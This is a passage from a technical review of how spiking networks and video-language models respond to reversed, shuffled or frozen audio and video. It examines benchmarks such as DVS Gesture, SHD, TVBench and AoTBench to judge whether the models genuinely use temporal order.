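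The networks may have recognised the reversed, equalised recordings by the intervals within each channel or by the coincidences between channels. Another experiment by the same researchers suggests that the coincidences matter more. They shifted spikes by random amounts with a standard deviation of 25 milliseconds. When each spike moved independently, accuracy stayed more than 10 points above the count-only level. When all the spikes in a channel moved together, accuracy fell to that level, even though the intervals within each channel were unchanged. The networks must have relied mainly on when channels were active relative to one another. Independent shifts leave this rough alignment in place because they partly cancel out over a channel's spikes.

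### Are delays more human-like?

Reversal lowered accuracy more for the network with delays than for the one without. Yu and colleagues suggest that networks with delays may be closer to human hearing, because people can't understand speech played backwards.

A simpler explanation is that the network with delays made better use of timing on forward recordings, so misleading timing should hurt it more. Delays can also tune a neuron to signals that arrive in a particular order, which supports this explanation. Any network that depends heavily on order should do badly on reversed input, whether or not it resembles a human listener. I3D also did badly on reversed Something-Something clips, but that isn't evidence that its vision is human-like.

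Failing the same test also makes listeners and the spiking networks only weakly similar. Listeners find reversed speech unintelligible, whereas the networks gave wrong answers more often than if they had ignored timing. A better comparison would give people the same reversed digits and check whether they and the networks mistake them for the same other digits. It would also help to compare networks with delays to networks without them, using networks that depend equally on timing in forward speech.

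### Event-camera datasets that don't need time

A search found no similar test on event-camera recordings. Other experiments give only indirect evidence of how networks would respond to one, and many of them test whether the standard datasets require timing at all.

A network can classify N-MNIST digits accurately without timing information. The sensor made three short movements in front of each handwritten digit. In *Is Neuromorphic MNIST Neuromorphic?*, Iyer, Chua and Li (2021) added up the ON events at each pixel during the first movement, which turned each recording into a single still image. An ordinary image network trained on these images scored 99.23%. Adding up the events from all three movements gave 99.18%. The highest score among the other methods they listed was 99.61%, so timing could add only a few tenths of a percentage point.

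The same approach worked much less well on DVS Gesture. The network scored 71.01% using one summed image per recording and leaving out the miscellaneous "other" class, compared with 94% to 97% for published methods. Iyer and colleagues concluded that the timing of events in this dataset does carry useful information.

Vicente-Sola and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They cut each recording into 50 windows, classified the image from each window separately and added up the predictions. This method scored 97.35% on all 11 classes, while a spiking network with the same layout scored at most 94.84%.

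Neither method uses temporal order, so order can't explain the 26-point difference between them. The most likely reason is blur. Summing a whole recording is like taking one long exposure, which smears a waving hand, while 50 short exposures show it in many separate positions. Vicente-Sola and colleagues also used a much deeper network, which may account for some of the difference.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested more datasets in *Spiking Neural Networks for Temporal Processing*. Their method, the Segregated Temporal Probe, trains a spiking network in three ways. The normal version lets information pass from one time step to the next. The second version still does so when the network makes predictions, but the training algorithm ignores how earlier steps affected later ones. In the third version, each neuron starts from zero at every step, so nothing carries over. The table gives the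 accuracies in percent. CIFAR10-DVS consists of ordinary pictures recorded from a screen with an event camera, and SSC is the set of spoken commands that Yu and colleagues also used.

| Dataset | Normal | Training ignores earlier steps | Nothing carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | 99.49 | 99.48 | 99.09 |
| CIFAR10-DVS | 78.50 | 79.00 | 80.00 |
| DVS Gesture | 95.14 | 95.83 | 94.44 |
| SHD | 86.48 | 85.07 | 68.51 |
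| SSC | 67.13 | 66.03 | 44.97 |

On DVS Gesture, removing all memory lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, or two of the 288 test recordings. Ma and colleagues looked at the recordings and found that most change little over time, so one good frame is enough to classify them.

Accuracy fell by 18 and 22 points on the speech datasets. Ma and colleagues still consider these datasets poor tests of temporal processing, because the second version did almost as well as the normal one. But that comparison concerns how a network has to be trained. On SHD and SSC, the network's answer clearly depends on earlier input, which is what matters for a reversed test.

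Researchers still treat DVS Gesture as a test of timing despite these findings. *A Time-Variant Spiking Neuron from a Unified State-Dynamics Perspective* (2026) lists it under "temporal classification". The paper reports 93.75% accuracy with a new type of neuron, 3.6 points lower than Vicente-Sola and colleagues got by classifying windows separately.

Relying on such datasets can also make a training method look better than it is. Some methods save memory by ignoring some or all of the effect of earlier time steps on later ones. Previous studies reported that these methods lost almost no accuracy, but Ma and colleagues point out that those studies mostly used datasets such as CIFAR10-DVS and DVS Gesture. On a task that does require remembering earlier inputs, recognising digits shown one pixel at a time, normal training scored 57.45% and a method that ignores all such effects scored 40.53%.

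### Clockwise and counterclockwise

Recognizing four of the 11 classes in DVS Gesture seems to require temporal order. In these classes, a person circles the left or right arm, either clockwise or counterclockwise. A clockwise circle played backwards is counterclockwise, so reversal swaps the two labels for each arm.

Oh and Lee left reversed recordings out of their training data for this reason. They describe the four classes as left/right and clockwise/counterclockwise pairs that differ "only in temporal order". This is wrong for left and right, because the two arms appear in different parts of the picture and reversing a recording of the left arm never produces one of the right. Iyer and colleagues trained a spiking network to learn typical snapshots of the gestures, each covering about 145 milliseconds. The network learned separate snapshots for the left and right hands, but clockwise,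 counterclockwise and waving movements of the same hand shared the same snapshots.

A network can recognise even the direction of rotation without using temporal order. The order-blind network of Vicente-Sola and colleagues scored 97% on the 11 classes, but could have scored only about 82% (9 of 11) if it couldn't tell clockwise from counterclockwise. Ma and colleagues also found that their network recognised the rotation classes when nothing carried over between steps. They attribute this to "distinguishable spatial features" without saying which ones.

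Oh and Lee identify a likely candidate, although it contradicts their own description of the classes. They divide recordings into 125-millisecond bins and say that the pattern of ON and OFF events within a bin separates the rotation classes. Like the white ball in the earlier example, a light hand moving against a dark background produces ON events in front and OFF events behind. A single bin therefore shows where the hand is on the circle and which way it is moving, which together give the direction of rotation.

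This would also explain why the snapshots that Iyer and colleagues' network learned did not separate the two directions. Each snapshot has a single value per pixel, so it can't distinguish ON from OFF events. Summing over a full circle would also remove the cue, because both kinds of event accumulate all the way round. A network that can't tell the directions apart can score at most about 80% on Iyer and colleagues' ten classes, which may explain part of their low score.

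A reversed test on DVS Gesture could be misleading, because a network can lose accuracy on it without using the order of the time windows. Reversing a recording properly includes swapping its polarities, so a network that classifies each window separately would mistake clockwise rotation for counterclockwise and vice versa. If its predictions changed on all four rotation classes and stayed the same on the rest, its accuracy would fall by about 36 points.

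Running the test again without swapping the polarities would reveal this. The network would receive the same images in the opposite order, so its reversal drop would be zero. A network that tracks the hand from one window to the next might still change its answer, but its input would be contradictory because the polarities would still indicate the original direction.

### Chains of gestures

Vicente-Sola and colleagues created a task that does require order by joining DVS Gesture recordings into the 81 chains of four gestures described earlier. They also made 96 chains of six gestures, in which no gesture occurs twice in a row. Each chain uses recordings of one person under one kind of lighting, so a change in appearance can't mark the boundary between gestures.

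The length of each gesture varies so that networks can't rely on fixed switching times. In the regular versions, a gesture takes up between 50% and 70% of its original recording. In the irregular version, it takes up between 20% and 100%, and only the first and last gestures have any time steps that are certain to belong to them.

Some of the networks normalise, or rescale, their internal signals using separate settings for each time step, so they can process the same image differently at different moments. The table gives the accuracies in percent.

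| Network | 81 chains, regular | 96 chains, regular | 96 chains, irregular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame by frame | 16.9 | 13.0 | not reported |
| Frame by frame, separate settings per step | 99.5 | 99.5 | 74.7 |
| Spiking | 86.0 | 80.6 | 68.7 |
| Spiking, separate settings per step | 95.8 | 96.3 | 91.2 |

The frame-by-frame network that scored 97% on single gestures failed on chains, scoring 13.0% across the 96 chains. That is still slightly higher than a network could score by only counting gestures. Such a network can distinguish ten combinations, so it can identify at most 10 of the 96 chains, or 10.4%. The frame-by-frame network must have used some other clue, perhaps the lengths of the gestures, unless the test set contained more examples of some chains than others.

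A network without spiking neurons could solve the regular chains almost perfectly if it had separate settings for each step. Even a single weight per layer for each step raised accuracy on the 81 chains to 89.4%. Vicente-Sola and colleagues examined these weights and found that some layers were active only when a particular gesture, such as the second, was certain to be on. The network had in effect learned when each gesture would occur. This was much less useful on the irregular chains, where accuracy fell by 25 points. The spiking network with separate settings lost only 5 points, so it must have been able to detect a change of gesture whenever it happened.

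Spiking neurons also have to discard past input at the right rate. If a neuron's level drops only by the threshold amount after a pulse, any surplus may trigger more pulses after the next gesture has begun. Without leak to drain the surplus, the spiking network scored 48.3% on the 81 chains. In 70% of its errors, it misclassified at least one gesture as a repeat of the previous one, compared with the 33% that Vicente-Sola and colleagues would expect by chance. Resetting the level to zero after each pulse raised the score to 92.6%, still without leak.

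These chains would make a clean reversed test if their gestures look the same backwards, as waving does. A chain ABCC would become CCBA, which is another class in the dataset. Nine of the 81 chains, such as ABBA, would keep their label, so a perfect network would score 11% under the original labels and 100% under the new ones. None of the 96 chains would keep its label, because that would require its third and fourth gestures to be the same. A perfect network's accuracy on them would therefore fall from 100% to zero under the original labels.

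### Memory without order

Other researchers have responded by building new benchmarks, but a task can require memory without requiring order. Ma and colleagues propose three tasks. In the first, a network predicts the next word in newspaper text. In the second, the digit task mentioned above, it receives the 784 pixels of an image one by one in a fixed scrambled order. In the third, called binary adding, it receives two sequences of zeros and ones and counts how many of the nine positions marked by the second sequence contain a one in the first. On all three tasks, accuracy or prediction quality fell when training ignored earlier steps, and fell further when nothing carried over from one step to the next.

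The correct answer in binary adding is

*y* = Σ *x*₁(*t*) *x*₂(*t*),

where *x*₁ is the first sequence, *x*₂ the second, and the sum runs over all time steps. Reversing both sequences doesn't change this sum. A network that solves the task perfectly therefore has a reversal drop of zero, as does a simple counter with no sense of order. The task is still difficult for spiking networks. With sequences of 100 steps, standard leaky neurons scored 29.6%, although a more elaborate type of neuron reached 100%.

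*Neuromorphic Sequential Arena* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used the same probe to check seven tasks closer to practical applications. In one, lip-reading from event-camera recordings of 100 spoken words, a standard spiking network scored 17.83%, and 2.01% when nothing carried over between time steps.

This is weaker evidence that lip-reading depends on time than it seems, because Chen and colleagues take the network's answer from the last of 200 time steps. If the network carries nothing over from earlier steps, its answer depends only on the last 0.5% of the recording, when the speaker may have finished the word, so it would do badly on almost any task. An order-blind network that added up its predictions over all 200 steps would be a fairer comparison, since that kind of network did so well on DVS Gesture.

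Two of the seven tasks should respond to reversal in a predictable way. In one, the network has to work out whether a robot following a list of commands ends up on the left or the right. Turning left and then going straight takes the robot to the left, but going straight and then turning left does not. In the other, the network has to locate a sound from the tiny differences in when it reaches four microphones. In a reversed recording, the microphone that the sound reached first appears to receive it last, so a network that uses these differences should place a distant source in roughly the opposite direction.

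*NeuroMorse* (Walters, Bethi and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset designed to carry almost all its information in timing. It encodes the 50 most common English words in Morse code, with one input channel for dots and one for dashes. Gaps last 5 time steps within a letter, 10 between letters and 15 between words. After 2,000 rounds of training, a three-layer spiking network identified 66% of the training words. Its accuracy was 4.25% on running text from Wikipedia articles, and 12.46% when all words outside the 50 were removed from that text.

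The 50 words have 36 different combinations of dot and dash totals. "The", for example, has five dots and one dash, a combination it shares only with "if". Given one word at a time, a network that ignored timing and only counted dots and dashes could still identify 36 of the 50, or 72%, which is more than the spiking network identified on the same words. Counting would be less useful in running text, where a network also has to find where each word begins and ends.

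Playing the words backwards would separate the two approaches, because reversal leaves the totals unchanged but alters the pattern of nearly every word. Only "I" and "an" are the same in both directions. "I" is two dots, and "an" is dot-dash followed by dash-dot.

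## How video-language models respond to reversed video

A video-language model receives a question along with the clip, and the wording of the question may reveal the answer. For example, most people could answer "Did the cook chop the onions before frying them?" without watching the video. A classifier, by contrast, chooses from the same list of labels for every clip, so any difference in its answers must come from the clips.

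*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (February 2026) presents REVEAL, a set of tests that measures how often models guess instead of relying on the video. The tests include cooking videos with the steps in an unusual order, blank videos, and videos unrelated to the question. When the models answered wrongly, they chose the answer that fits the usual recipe 56% to 70% of the time, compared with 3% for people. The right response to a ten-second blank video was to decline to answer, which Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, did only 9% of the time.

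Text can also override what the video shows. In another REVEAL test, a user confidently describes an action in the wrong direction, such as pouring milk out of a bowl instead of into it. People rejected 97% of such claims and Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 81%. Qwen2.5-VL-72B rejected 40%, which is worse than guessing.

Reversing a clip changes the correct answer to some questions but not others. Shin, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Before It Fades*, sort the questions in the TempCompass benchmark this way. The answer changes for questions about the direction of movement, the order of events and changes in an object, such as whether it is growing, but not for questions about speed or the type of action.

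Researchers use reversed video in three tasks. If a clip of a burning candle is played backwards, so that the candle grows, they can ask a model the usual question, such as what is happening to the candle, ask whether the clip is running backwards, or ask which of two opposite descriptions fits. A model may succeed at one task and fail at another. To pick the right description, it only has to follow the change, but to say that the clip is running backwards, it also has to know that candles don't grow.

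### The usual questions

In June 2025, Xue and colleagues tested three open models of about 7 billion parameters, LLaVA-OneVision, LLaVA-Video and Qwen2.5-VL, on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They chose these three from eight small models because they had high accuracy on TVBench and their accuracy dropped sharply when the videos were reversed. A model that ignored temporal order would have made every benchmark look insensitive to it.

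The table gives the average accuracy of the three models in percent. The drops are calculated from unrounded figures. The last column is the temporal divergence score, which measures how much reversal shifts the models' confidence in each option.

| Benchmark | Forward | Reversed | Shuffled | Reversal drop | Temporal divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVBench | 52.3 | 34.1 | 41.9 | 18.2 | 0.55 |
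| TempCompass | 71.9 | 55.3 | 63.5 | 16.7 | 0.46 |
| Vinoground (choose the caption) | 65.1 | 37.1 | 51.7 | 28.0 | 0.41 |
| Vinoground (choose the video) | 57.0 | 54.8 | 50.3 | 2.1 | 0.21 |
| Video-MME (short videos) | 73.2 | 71.0 | 70.7 | 2.1 | 0.11 |
| Perception Test | 64.5 | 61.9 | 62.7 | 2.6 | 0.08 |
| NExT-QA | 80.6 | 79.1 | 79.5 | 1.5 | 0.07 |
| TemporalBench (short videos) | 64.4 | 60.7 | 61.9 | 3.6 | 0.06 |
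| VITATECS | 85.3 | 83.4 | 84.6 | 1.9 | 0.04 |

TVBench, TempCompass and the caption questions in Vinoground clearly depend on temporal order. On the rest, the models lost less than 4 points when the video ran backwards. The rest include TemporalBench and VITATECS, which were built to test temporal understanding, so a benchmark's name or purpose is a poor guide to whether it depends on order.

The small drop on Vinoground's video questions is probably misleading. In these questions, the model receives one caption and two clips, joined by two seconds of black, and has to say which clip fits. Reversing the joined video reverses the events in each clip, but it also swaps the clips' positions. Suppose the caption says that a man eats and then watches television, which the first clip shows, while the second shows him watching television and then eating. After reversal, the second clip comes first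 and now shows him eating first, so "the first clip" is still the right answer. Shuffling doesn't preserve the right answer in this way, and it lowers accuracy to chance. If Xue and colleagues reversed the joined video as a whole, as the scores suggest, the models may have used order here too.

### Is the clip running backwards?

Xue and colleagues also built a benchmark called AoTBench (for "arrow of time"). In one part, the model receives a clip and its reversal, again with black frames between them, and must identify which runs backwards. In 2025, nearly all the open models they tested gave the same answer whatever the video showed. These models scored 50.0% on one set of clips and around 51.6% on another. GPT-4o scored only slightly higher, at 52.8% and 54.0%.

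*Which Way Does Time Flow?* (Matta, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people, using single clips. The clips came from a 2023 experiment in which ten people watched 360 three-second videos of everyday scenes, once forwards and once backwards. The viewers were wrong about 39% of the reversed clips but only 9% of the forward ones. They did worst on repetitive movements, which often look normal in reverse.

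Matta and colleagues left out repetitive movements and kept only clips on which people largely agreed. The remaining 212 clips include vehicles driving, objects falling, explosions and people cutting things. On these clips and their reversals, people scored 89.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.1% in its best setting, GPT-4.1 60.1%, GPT-5 57.8% and GPT-4o 52.6%. Open models scored about 50%.

The selection raised the human score, since the error rates on all 360 clips imply an average human score of about 76%. It also removed the most ambiguous clips from the models' test, so it can't explain why the models did so badly.

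Like the human viewers, most of the models tended to answer "forward", but much more strongly. GPT-4o gave this answer for 87% of the clips and Qwen2-VL-7B for all of them. Showing GPT-4.1 all 30 frames per second instead of two raised its accuracy only from 57.3% to 60.6%, so missing frames were not the main problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 61.1% to 58.7% when it was allowed more reasoning. With 424 videos, each score has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the drop is weak evidence that more reasoning does harm, but it clearly didn't help much.

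The footage does contain information about playback direction. In 2018, a much smaller network that Wei and colleagues trained to detect playback direction matched human viewers on clips from Flickr. *Tracing the Arrow of Time* (Han, Cheng and colleagues, May 2026) reported a video-language model that scored 98.1% on Matta and colleagues' clips, well above the human score.

Han and colleagues trained their model on forward and reversed videos, including some from Moments in Time, which also supplied the test clips. Familiar footage can't fully explain the result, because a version that learned direction only from Something-Something scored 95.1%. Training on reversed videos may also teach a model to spot traces of compression, which would be of little use to human viewers. The result shows what a specialised model can do, and the 2025 scores are weak evidence of how the general models of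 late 2026 would perform.

### Matching clips to opposite descriptions

Another part of AoTBench uses RTime, a dataset of clips with separate human captions for the forward and reversed versions. Given a clip and both captions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the right caption 66.6% of the time and GPT-4o 69.5%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was at chance when asked which clip ran backwards, so it must have encoded some information about direction that it couldn't use for that task.

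Oyama and colleagues tested how well Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B could find the clip that matches a description in RTime, a dataset that includes video clips and their reversals. The model turns each clip and description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and ranks clips by how closely their embeddings match the description's. The top result was correct for 89.5% of descriptions when the collection held only forward clips, and for 55.5% when it also held their reversals. If the model still found either the right clip or its reversal 89.5% of the time, it chose the right direction in about 62% of those cases.

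Models can also describe a video in their own words instead of choosing from options. In one example from REVEAL, a model described a reversed video of a melting candle as a candle melting normally. REVEAL's scores for free descriptions cover other disruptions, such as shuffled frames, missing sections and mixed scenes. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 31% of these, compared with 91% of purely visual changes such as an inserted object. People detected 97% of the temporal disruptions and 93% of the visual changes. Increasing the size of Qwen2.5-VL from 7 to 72 billion parameters raised its score on visual changes from 19% to 56%, but its score on temporal disruptions stayed at about 3%.

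### Judging one description at a time

Developers also use video-language models to judge whether a description fits a video. In *From Knowing to Judging Temporal Relations in Video LLM-as-a-Judge* (November 2026), Choi, Kang and colleagues found that this judgment is harder than answering a question about the same events. They tested Qwen3-VL-8B on videos of two events in a known order. The model was right 64% of the time when asked which event came first, and 62% when choosing between two descriptions with opposite orders. When it rated each description separately, it gave the correct one the higher score only 52% of the time.

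For their main tests, Choi and colleagues gave each video six descriptions of three events, one in the right order and five in wrong orders. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen correct description scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, usually from a different video. If the score contains no information about order, this probability is 50%.

Scores are also hard to compare across videos, because some videos get high scores for every description. In a preliminary test with one correct and one wrong description per video, subtracting each video's average score raised the probability from 54% to 69%. In practice, a judge with only one description to rate can't make this correction.

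Choi and colleagues then trained the judges without human labels. A model described three segments of a video, and the judges learned to score the descriptions higher in their original order than with two of them swapped. The table shows the results in percent for videos from Charades, a dataset of everyday household activities.

| Judge | Original frames | Shuffled | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
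| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.6 | 54.1 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained | 81.8 | 53.0 | 39.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 52.0 | 51.4 | 50.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, trained | 78.6 | 50.7 | 33.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 74.2 | 51.9 | 37.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, trained | 86.4 | 50.2 | 33.6 |

The gains from training disappear when the frames are shuffled, so they must depend on frame order. The wording of the descriptions can't explain much, because the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B scored only 56% on Charades without video.

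All three trained judges score below 50% on reversed frames, as they should, because one of the five "wrong" descriptions lists the events in exactly the reverse order and so becomes the correct one. Under the original labels, a perfect judge would get 40% if it gave every other order the same low score, and 0% if it gave partial credit for pairs of events in the right order.

Two of the judges already scored below 50% before training, so only LLaVA-NeXT-Video's score on reversed frames changed much. Training raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score by 10 points on the original frames but lowered it by only 1 point on reversed ones.

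Even without special training, a model can follow the order of events well when the events are simple. On CLEVRER, a set of five-second animations of colliding objects, InternVL3.5-8B without such training scored 92.5% on original frames and 22.8% on reversed ones.

Reversal can also make events harder to recognise. Choi and colleagues tested whether the judges could detect when a description included an event from another video. The trained Qwen3-VL-8B's score on this task fell from 85.7% to 75.6% when the Charades videos ran backwards, but only from 99.7% to 98.8% on CLEVRER. This is probably because a collision still looks like a collision in reverse, whereas picking up a towel looks like putting it down.

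### Rewarding different answers

ArrowRL, the training method that Xue and colleagues introduced with AoTBench, rewards a model for responding differently to a video and its reversal. The model produces eight responses to the forward video and one to the reversed video. Each forward response earns

reward = *s*(response, reference) + 0.5 × [1 − *s*(response, reversed response)],

where *s* is a similarity between 0 and 1 and the reference is the correct answer from the training data. Another language model estimates the similarity of longer answers. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely.

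In one example, the response to the reversed video describes someone picking up a piece of cheese. For the forward video, a response about arranging cheese gets 0.6 for the bracketed term, while a more specific one about placing a piece on the table gets 0.8. If both are equally similar to the reference, the more specific response scores 0.1 higher overall.

Some videos should get the same answer in both directions. ArrowRL therefore drops the second term when the model's response to the reversed video has a similarity above 0.5 to the reference. This rule can't distinguish a video that looks the same in reverse from one whose reversal the model failed to notice. If a model says "opening" for both versions of a door video and the reference is "opening", ArrowRL drops the term even though the model ignored the direction. The reversed video can still provide a useful signal if it also appears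 in training with its own reference, "closing", as the captioned clips from RTime do.

The table shows accuracy in percent before and after training, as of June 2025. Chance is 50% on the first three tasks, 39.3% on the fourth and 16.7% on the last. The fourth task consists of the 1,800 AoTBench questions that Xue and colleagues chose for sensitivity to reversal. The score on the last task is the percentage of Vinoground pairs for which the model matched both captions and both videos correctly.

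| Model | Which is reversed? (film clips) | Which is reversed? (UCF101) | Choose the caption | Sensitive questions | Vinoground pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 50.0 → 54.2 | 51.6 → 57.4 | 62.4 → 66.1 | 46.2 → 53.2 | 14.8 → 17.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 50.0 → 69.1 | 51.6 → 72.6 | 62.3 → 68.8 | 44.3 → 51.1 | 14.4 → 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.0 → 51.4 | 51.6 → 54.8 | 66.6 → 69.6 | 49.6 → 58.8 | 16.4 → 27.2 |

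Only Qwen2-VL-7B became much better at detecting reversed clips. Its gain on UCF101 may be partly due to training on other clips from that dataset and to the compression traces that Wei and colleagues found there, but it improved almost as much on the film clips.

The sensitive questions left plenty of room for improvement, because the selection excluded any that LLaVA-OneVision, LLaVA-Video and Qwen2.5-VL all answered correctly.

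Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B without the second term of the reward lowered its average on AoTBench by 0.6 points. The full method raised the average by 4.5 points, and ordinary training on the same examples raised it by 1.2.

*What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) also used rewards, for tasks such as naming the playback direction and putting shuffled groups of frames back in order. Choi and colleagues cite it for the finding that models can improve on temporal benchmarks without becoming sensitive to the order of the frames. Testing the trained model on reversed and shuffled videos, as Choi and colleagues did with their judges, can check whether it has become sensitive to order.

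### Where the direction gets lost

In most video-language models, a vision encoder turns frames into features, and a smaller network called a projector converts these into input for the language model, which produces the answer. Han and colleagues tested each stage separately.

Han and colleagues trained small classifiers to detect playback direction from the features of several encoders. With V-JEPA's features, accuracy reached 88.8% on Matta and colleagues' clips, about the same as people's. With features from DINOv2 and the encoders of Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, it was between 49.5% and 50.7%. Han and colleagues conclude that encoders need to model change across frames explicitly.

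The DINOv2 result doesn't support this conclusion, because the design of the test guaranteed that score. Han and colleagues used attentive probing, which ignores frame order when the encoder processes each frame separately, as DINOv2 does. A clip and its reverse therefore get the same prediction, and since the test contains every clip in both directions, the score had to be exactly 50%. Bagad and Zisserman got good results from DINOv2 on opposite actions by keeping its features in order.

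Qwen2.5-VL's encoder is nearly insensitive to frame order. REVEAL found that the encoder combines frames in pairs, treats the two frames in each pair almost identically and doesn't compare one pair with another. The language model can still recover the order because it receives the pairs in sequence.

Han and colleagues then connected InternVideo2, an encoder whose features had scored 81.1%, to a language model and trained the combination to detect reversed clips. Accuracy depended heavily on the projector, the component that passes the encoder's output to the language model. With a Q-Former, which condenses the video into a fixed number of learned summaries, accuracy stayed close to chance. A simpler projector that kept all 16 time steps and reduced only the spatial detail reached 92.0% with 256 features. A projector that kept more spatial detail but only four time steps reached 78.8%, also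 with 256 features.

Training an encoder to match text can also make a video's direction harder to detect from the encoder's output. In the original InternVideo2, a small classifier could detect direction from the early layers through to the last. In a later version, trained to match videos with text, the classifier's accuracy also rose in the early layers but fell to chance by the last. Some information about direction remained, since a language model trained on that version's output still reached 82.6% accuracy.

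Learning to detect playback direction also improved accuracy on some other tasks, by up to 6.0 points on the VITATECS questions about direction and up to 1.3 points on TVBench. VITATECS was on average the least sensitive benchmark in Xue and colleagues' analysis, but a group of its questions may still depend on direction.

Oyama and colleagues measured how much information about playback direction remains in the final embeddings of their retrieval model. In RTime, the embeddings of a clip and its reversal had an average cosine similarity of 0.95. The average Euclidean distance between them was 0.29, compared with 0.67 between the embeddings of the two opposite descriptions.

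The two difference vectors were also almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.09. A description favours one clip over its reversal only to the extent that these vectors point in the same direction. Multiplying the averages (0.67 × 0.29 × 0.09) gives a combined advantage of about 0.017 for the two correct matches, so small differences between clips can easily reverse the ranking.

Some earlier layers of the model contained more information about direction than its final layer. Of its 36 layers, layer 15 was best for telling a clip from its reversal, and layer 25 was best for telling opposite actions apart. Information about appearance stayed level from layer 25 to the output. Blocking comparisons between frames from layer 12 onwards lowered the model's score on opposite actions by 10.6 points, but blocking them only from layer 24 onwards changed the score by at most 0.5 points. The model had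 therefore finished combining frames by layer 24, and later layers lost some of the information about direction.

Shin and colleagues found a similar pattern in three question-answering models. They ran each model on 50 videos and their reversals, then subtracted its internal state for the reversed video from its state for the forward one. The difference was largest in the middle-to-late layers and shrank towards the output. It was much smaller when the question was whether the video was filmed indoors or whether a week has seven days, so the models used frame order mainly when the question required it.

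The method adds this difference back into the model's later layers while it answers, without training. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on TempCompass from 73.4% to 75.6% and Qwen3-VL-8B's score on TVBench from 49.9% to 52.6%. Subtracting the difference instead lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score by 36 points on questions about changes in an object and 27 points on questions about the order of events, but by less than 1 point on questions about actions or speed.

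The method did not change scores on the AoTBench task of saying which of two joined clips runs backwards, and all three models stayed at 50.0% and 51.6%. The format of the task probably explains this. A clip followed by black and then its own reversal is the same sequence when played backwards, so the forward and reversed inputs are identical, apart from small effects of frame sampling, and the method has no difference to add. Scores also hardly changed on the task of choosing which of two joined clips fits a caption, which has the same format.

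## When accuracy falls although the network has not learned how the action unfolds

Suppose a classifier uses only the last frame of each clip. It labels the clip "opening" if the door is open in that frame and "closing" if the door is shut, so it gets every forward clip right. A reversed clip of someone opening a door ends with the door shut, so the classifier labels it "closing", and it gets every reversed clip wrong. Its reversal drop is 100 points, the largest possible, although it never compares frames.

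Because it matters which frame comes last, the drop shows that the classifier depends on temporal order, but not that it follows the door's movement.

*Precondition and Effect Reasoning for Action Recognition* (2021) suggests how many classes a classifier could identify with this shortcut. It labels each of the 174 Something-Something classes with the state of things before and after the action. There are only 88 different end states, so a classifier that used only the end state could get at most 88 classes right, or about half. For example, "opening something" and "pretending to close something" both end with something open. A classifier could separate these two classes by comparing the first and last frames, while still ignoring everything in between.

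Reversal can also change many answers on real videos through the first and last frames alone. Zhang and colleagues' formula responds only to the difference between those two frames, and reversal changed about 70% of its answers.

The last-frame classifier switches to the opposite action every time a video is reversed, so checking for that switch doesn't expose the shortcut either. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* found that reversal often switched the predictions of V-JEPA encoders to the opposite action, and concluded that these encoders treat temporal direction as "a causal concept". Recognising the start and end states of an action could produce the same switches.

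### Separating the last frame from the movement

Shuffling the frames doesn't show whether a classifier follows the door's movement or looks only at the last frame, because accuracy falls to about 50% either way. The last-frame classifier now sees a random frame, which shows the door more open than shut about half the time if the door opens steadily. The classifier that follows movement loses its cue because the door no longer moves consistently in either direction.

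The table gives the accuracy, in percent, that each classifier should reach on doors that open or close steadily.

| Test clip | Looks at the last frame | Follows the movement |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 100 | 100 |
| Reversed | 0 | 0 |
| Shuffled | about 50 | about 50 |
| Last frame only, repeated | 100 | about 50 |
| First half only | about 50 | 100 |
| Second half only | 100 | 100 |

Oyama and colleagues ran the half-clip test on a variant of their retrieval model. They used only the first or second half of each clip and showed every frame twice to keep the length the same. The table shows how many points the trained model gained over its base model at telling opposite actions apart.

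| Input | CiA-Charades | CiA-EPIC |
|---|---|---|
| Whole clip | 8.2 | 10.1 |
| First half | 5.4 | 6.8 |
| Second half | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Shuffled | −0.5 | −0.1 |

If the model had mainly learned to recognise how actions end, the second half should have preserved most of the gain. It preserved only 15% on CiA-Charades and 48% on CiA-EPIC, while the first half preserved about two thirds on both. Oyama and colleagues conclude that the gain depends on frame order and not mainly on the end state.

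However, the test does not rule out a similar shortcut. A classifier that looks only at the first frame and answers "opening" if the door starts shut would also do well on first halves and badly on second halves. A short stretch from the middle of each clip would test for both shortcuts, because the door stays about half open throughout that stretch.

Another approach is to train a separate classifier on end frames alone, to see how much they could contribute. In Bagad and Zisserman's tests on opposite actions, one end frame helped somewhat, but accuracy kept rising until they used about 16 frames. The clips therefore contain useful information beyond the end frames, though a particular network may not have learned to use it.

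### Unfamiliar input

A network may also fail on a repeated last frame because it was never trained on clips without motion. Huang, Ramanathan and colleagues measured this effect in *What Makes a Video a Video* (2018), where they removed motion from clips instead of reversing it.

C3D takes 16 frames at a time. Replacing each clip with 16 copies of one of its frames lowered the network's accuracy from 79% to 54% on UCF101 and from 47% to 31% on Kinetics. This seems to suggest that motion contributed 25 points on UCF101 and 16 on Kinetics.

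Huang and colleagues identified two other possible causes for the drop in accuracy. Still clips differ from the training data, and the chosen frame might be a poor one, such as an empty ice rink in a clip of skating. They corrected for each cause separately.

For the first, they trained a second network, called a generator, to turn one frame into a 16-frame clip. The generator receives no other frames from the clip and no label, so it has to invent any movement. Training only pushes its clips to produce much the same internal features in C3D as the real clips do, so they don't need to look realistic.

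For the second, they ran each candidate frame through the generator and C3D and kept the frame that produced C3D's most confident prediction. This choice doesn't depend on the order of the frames.

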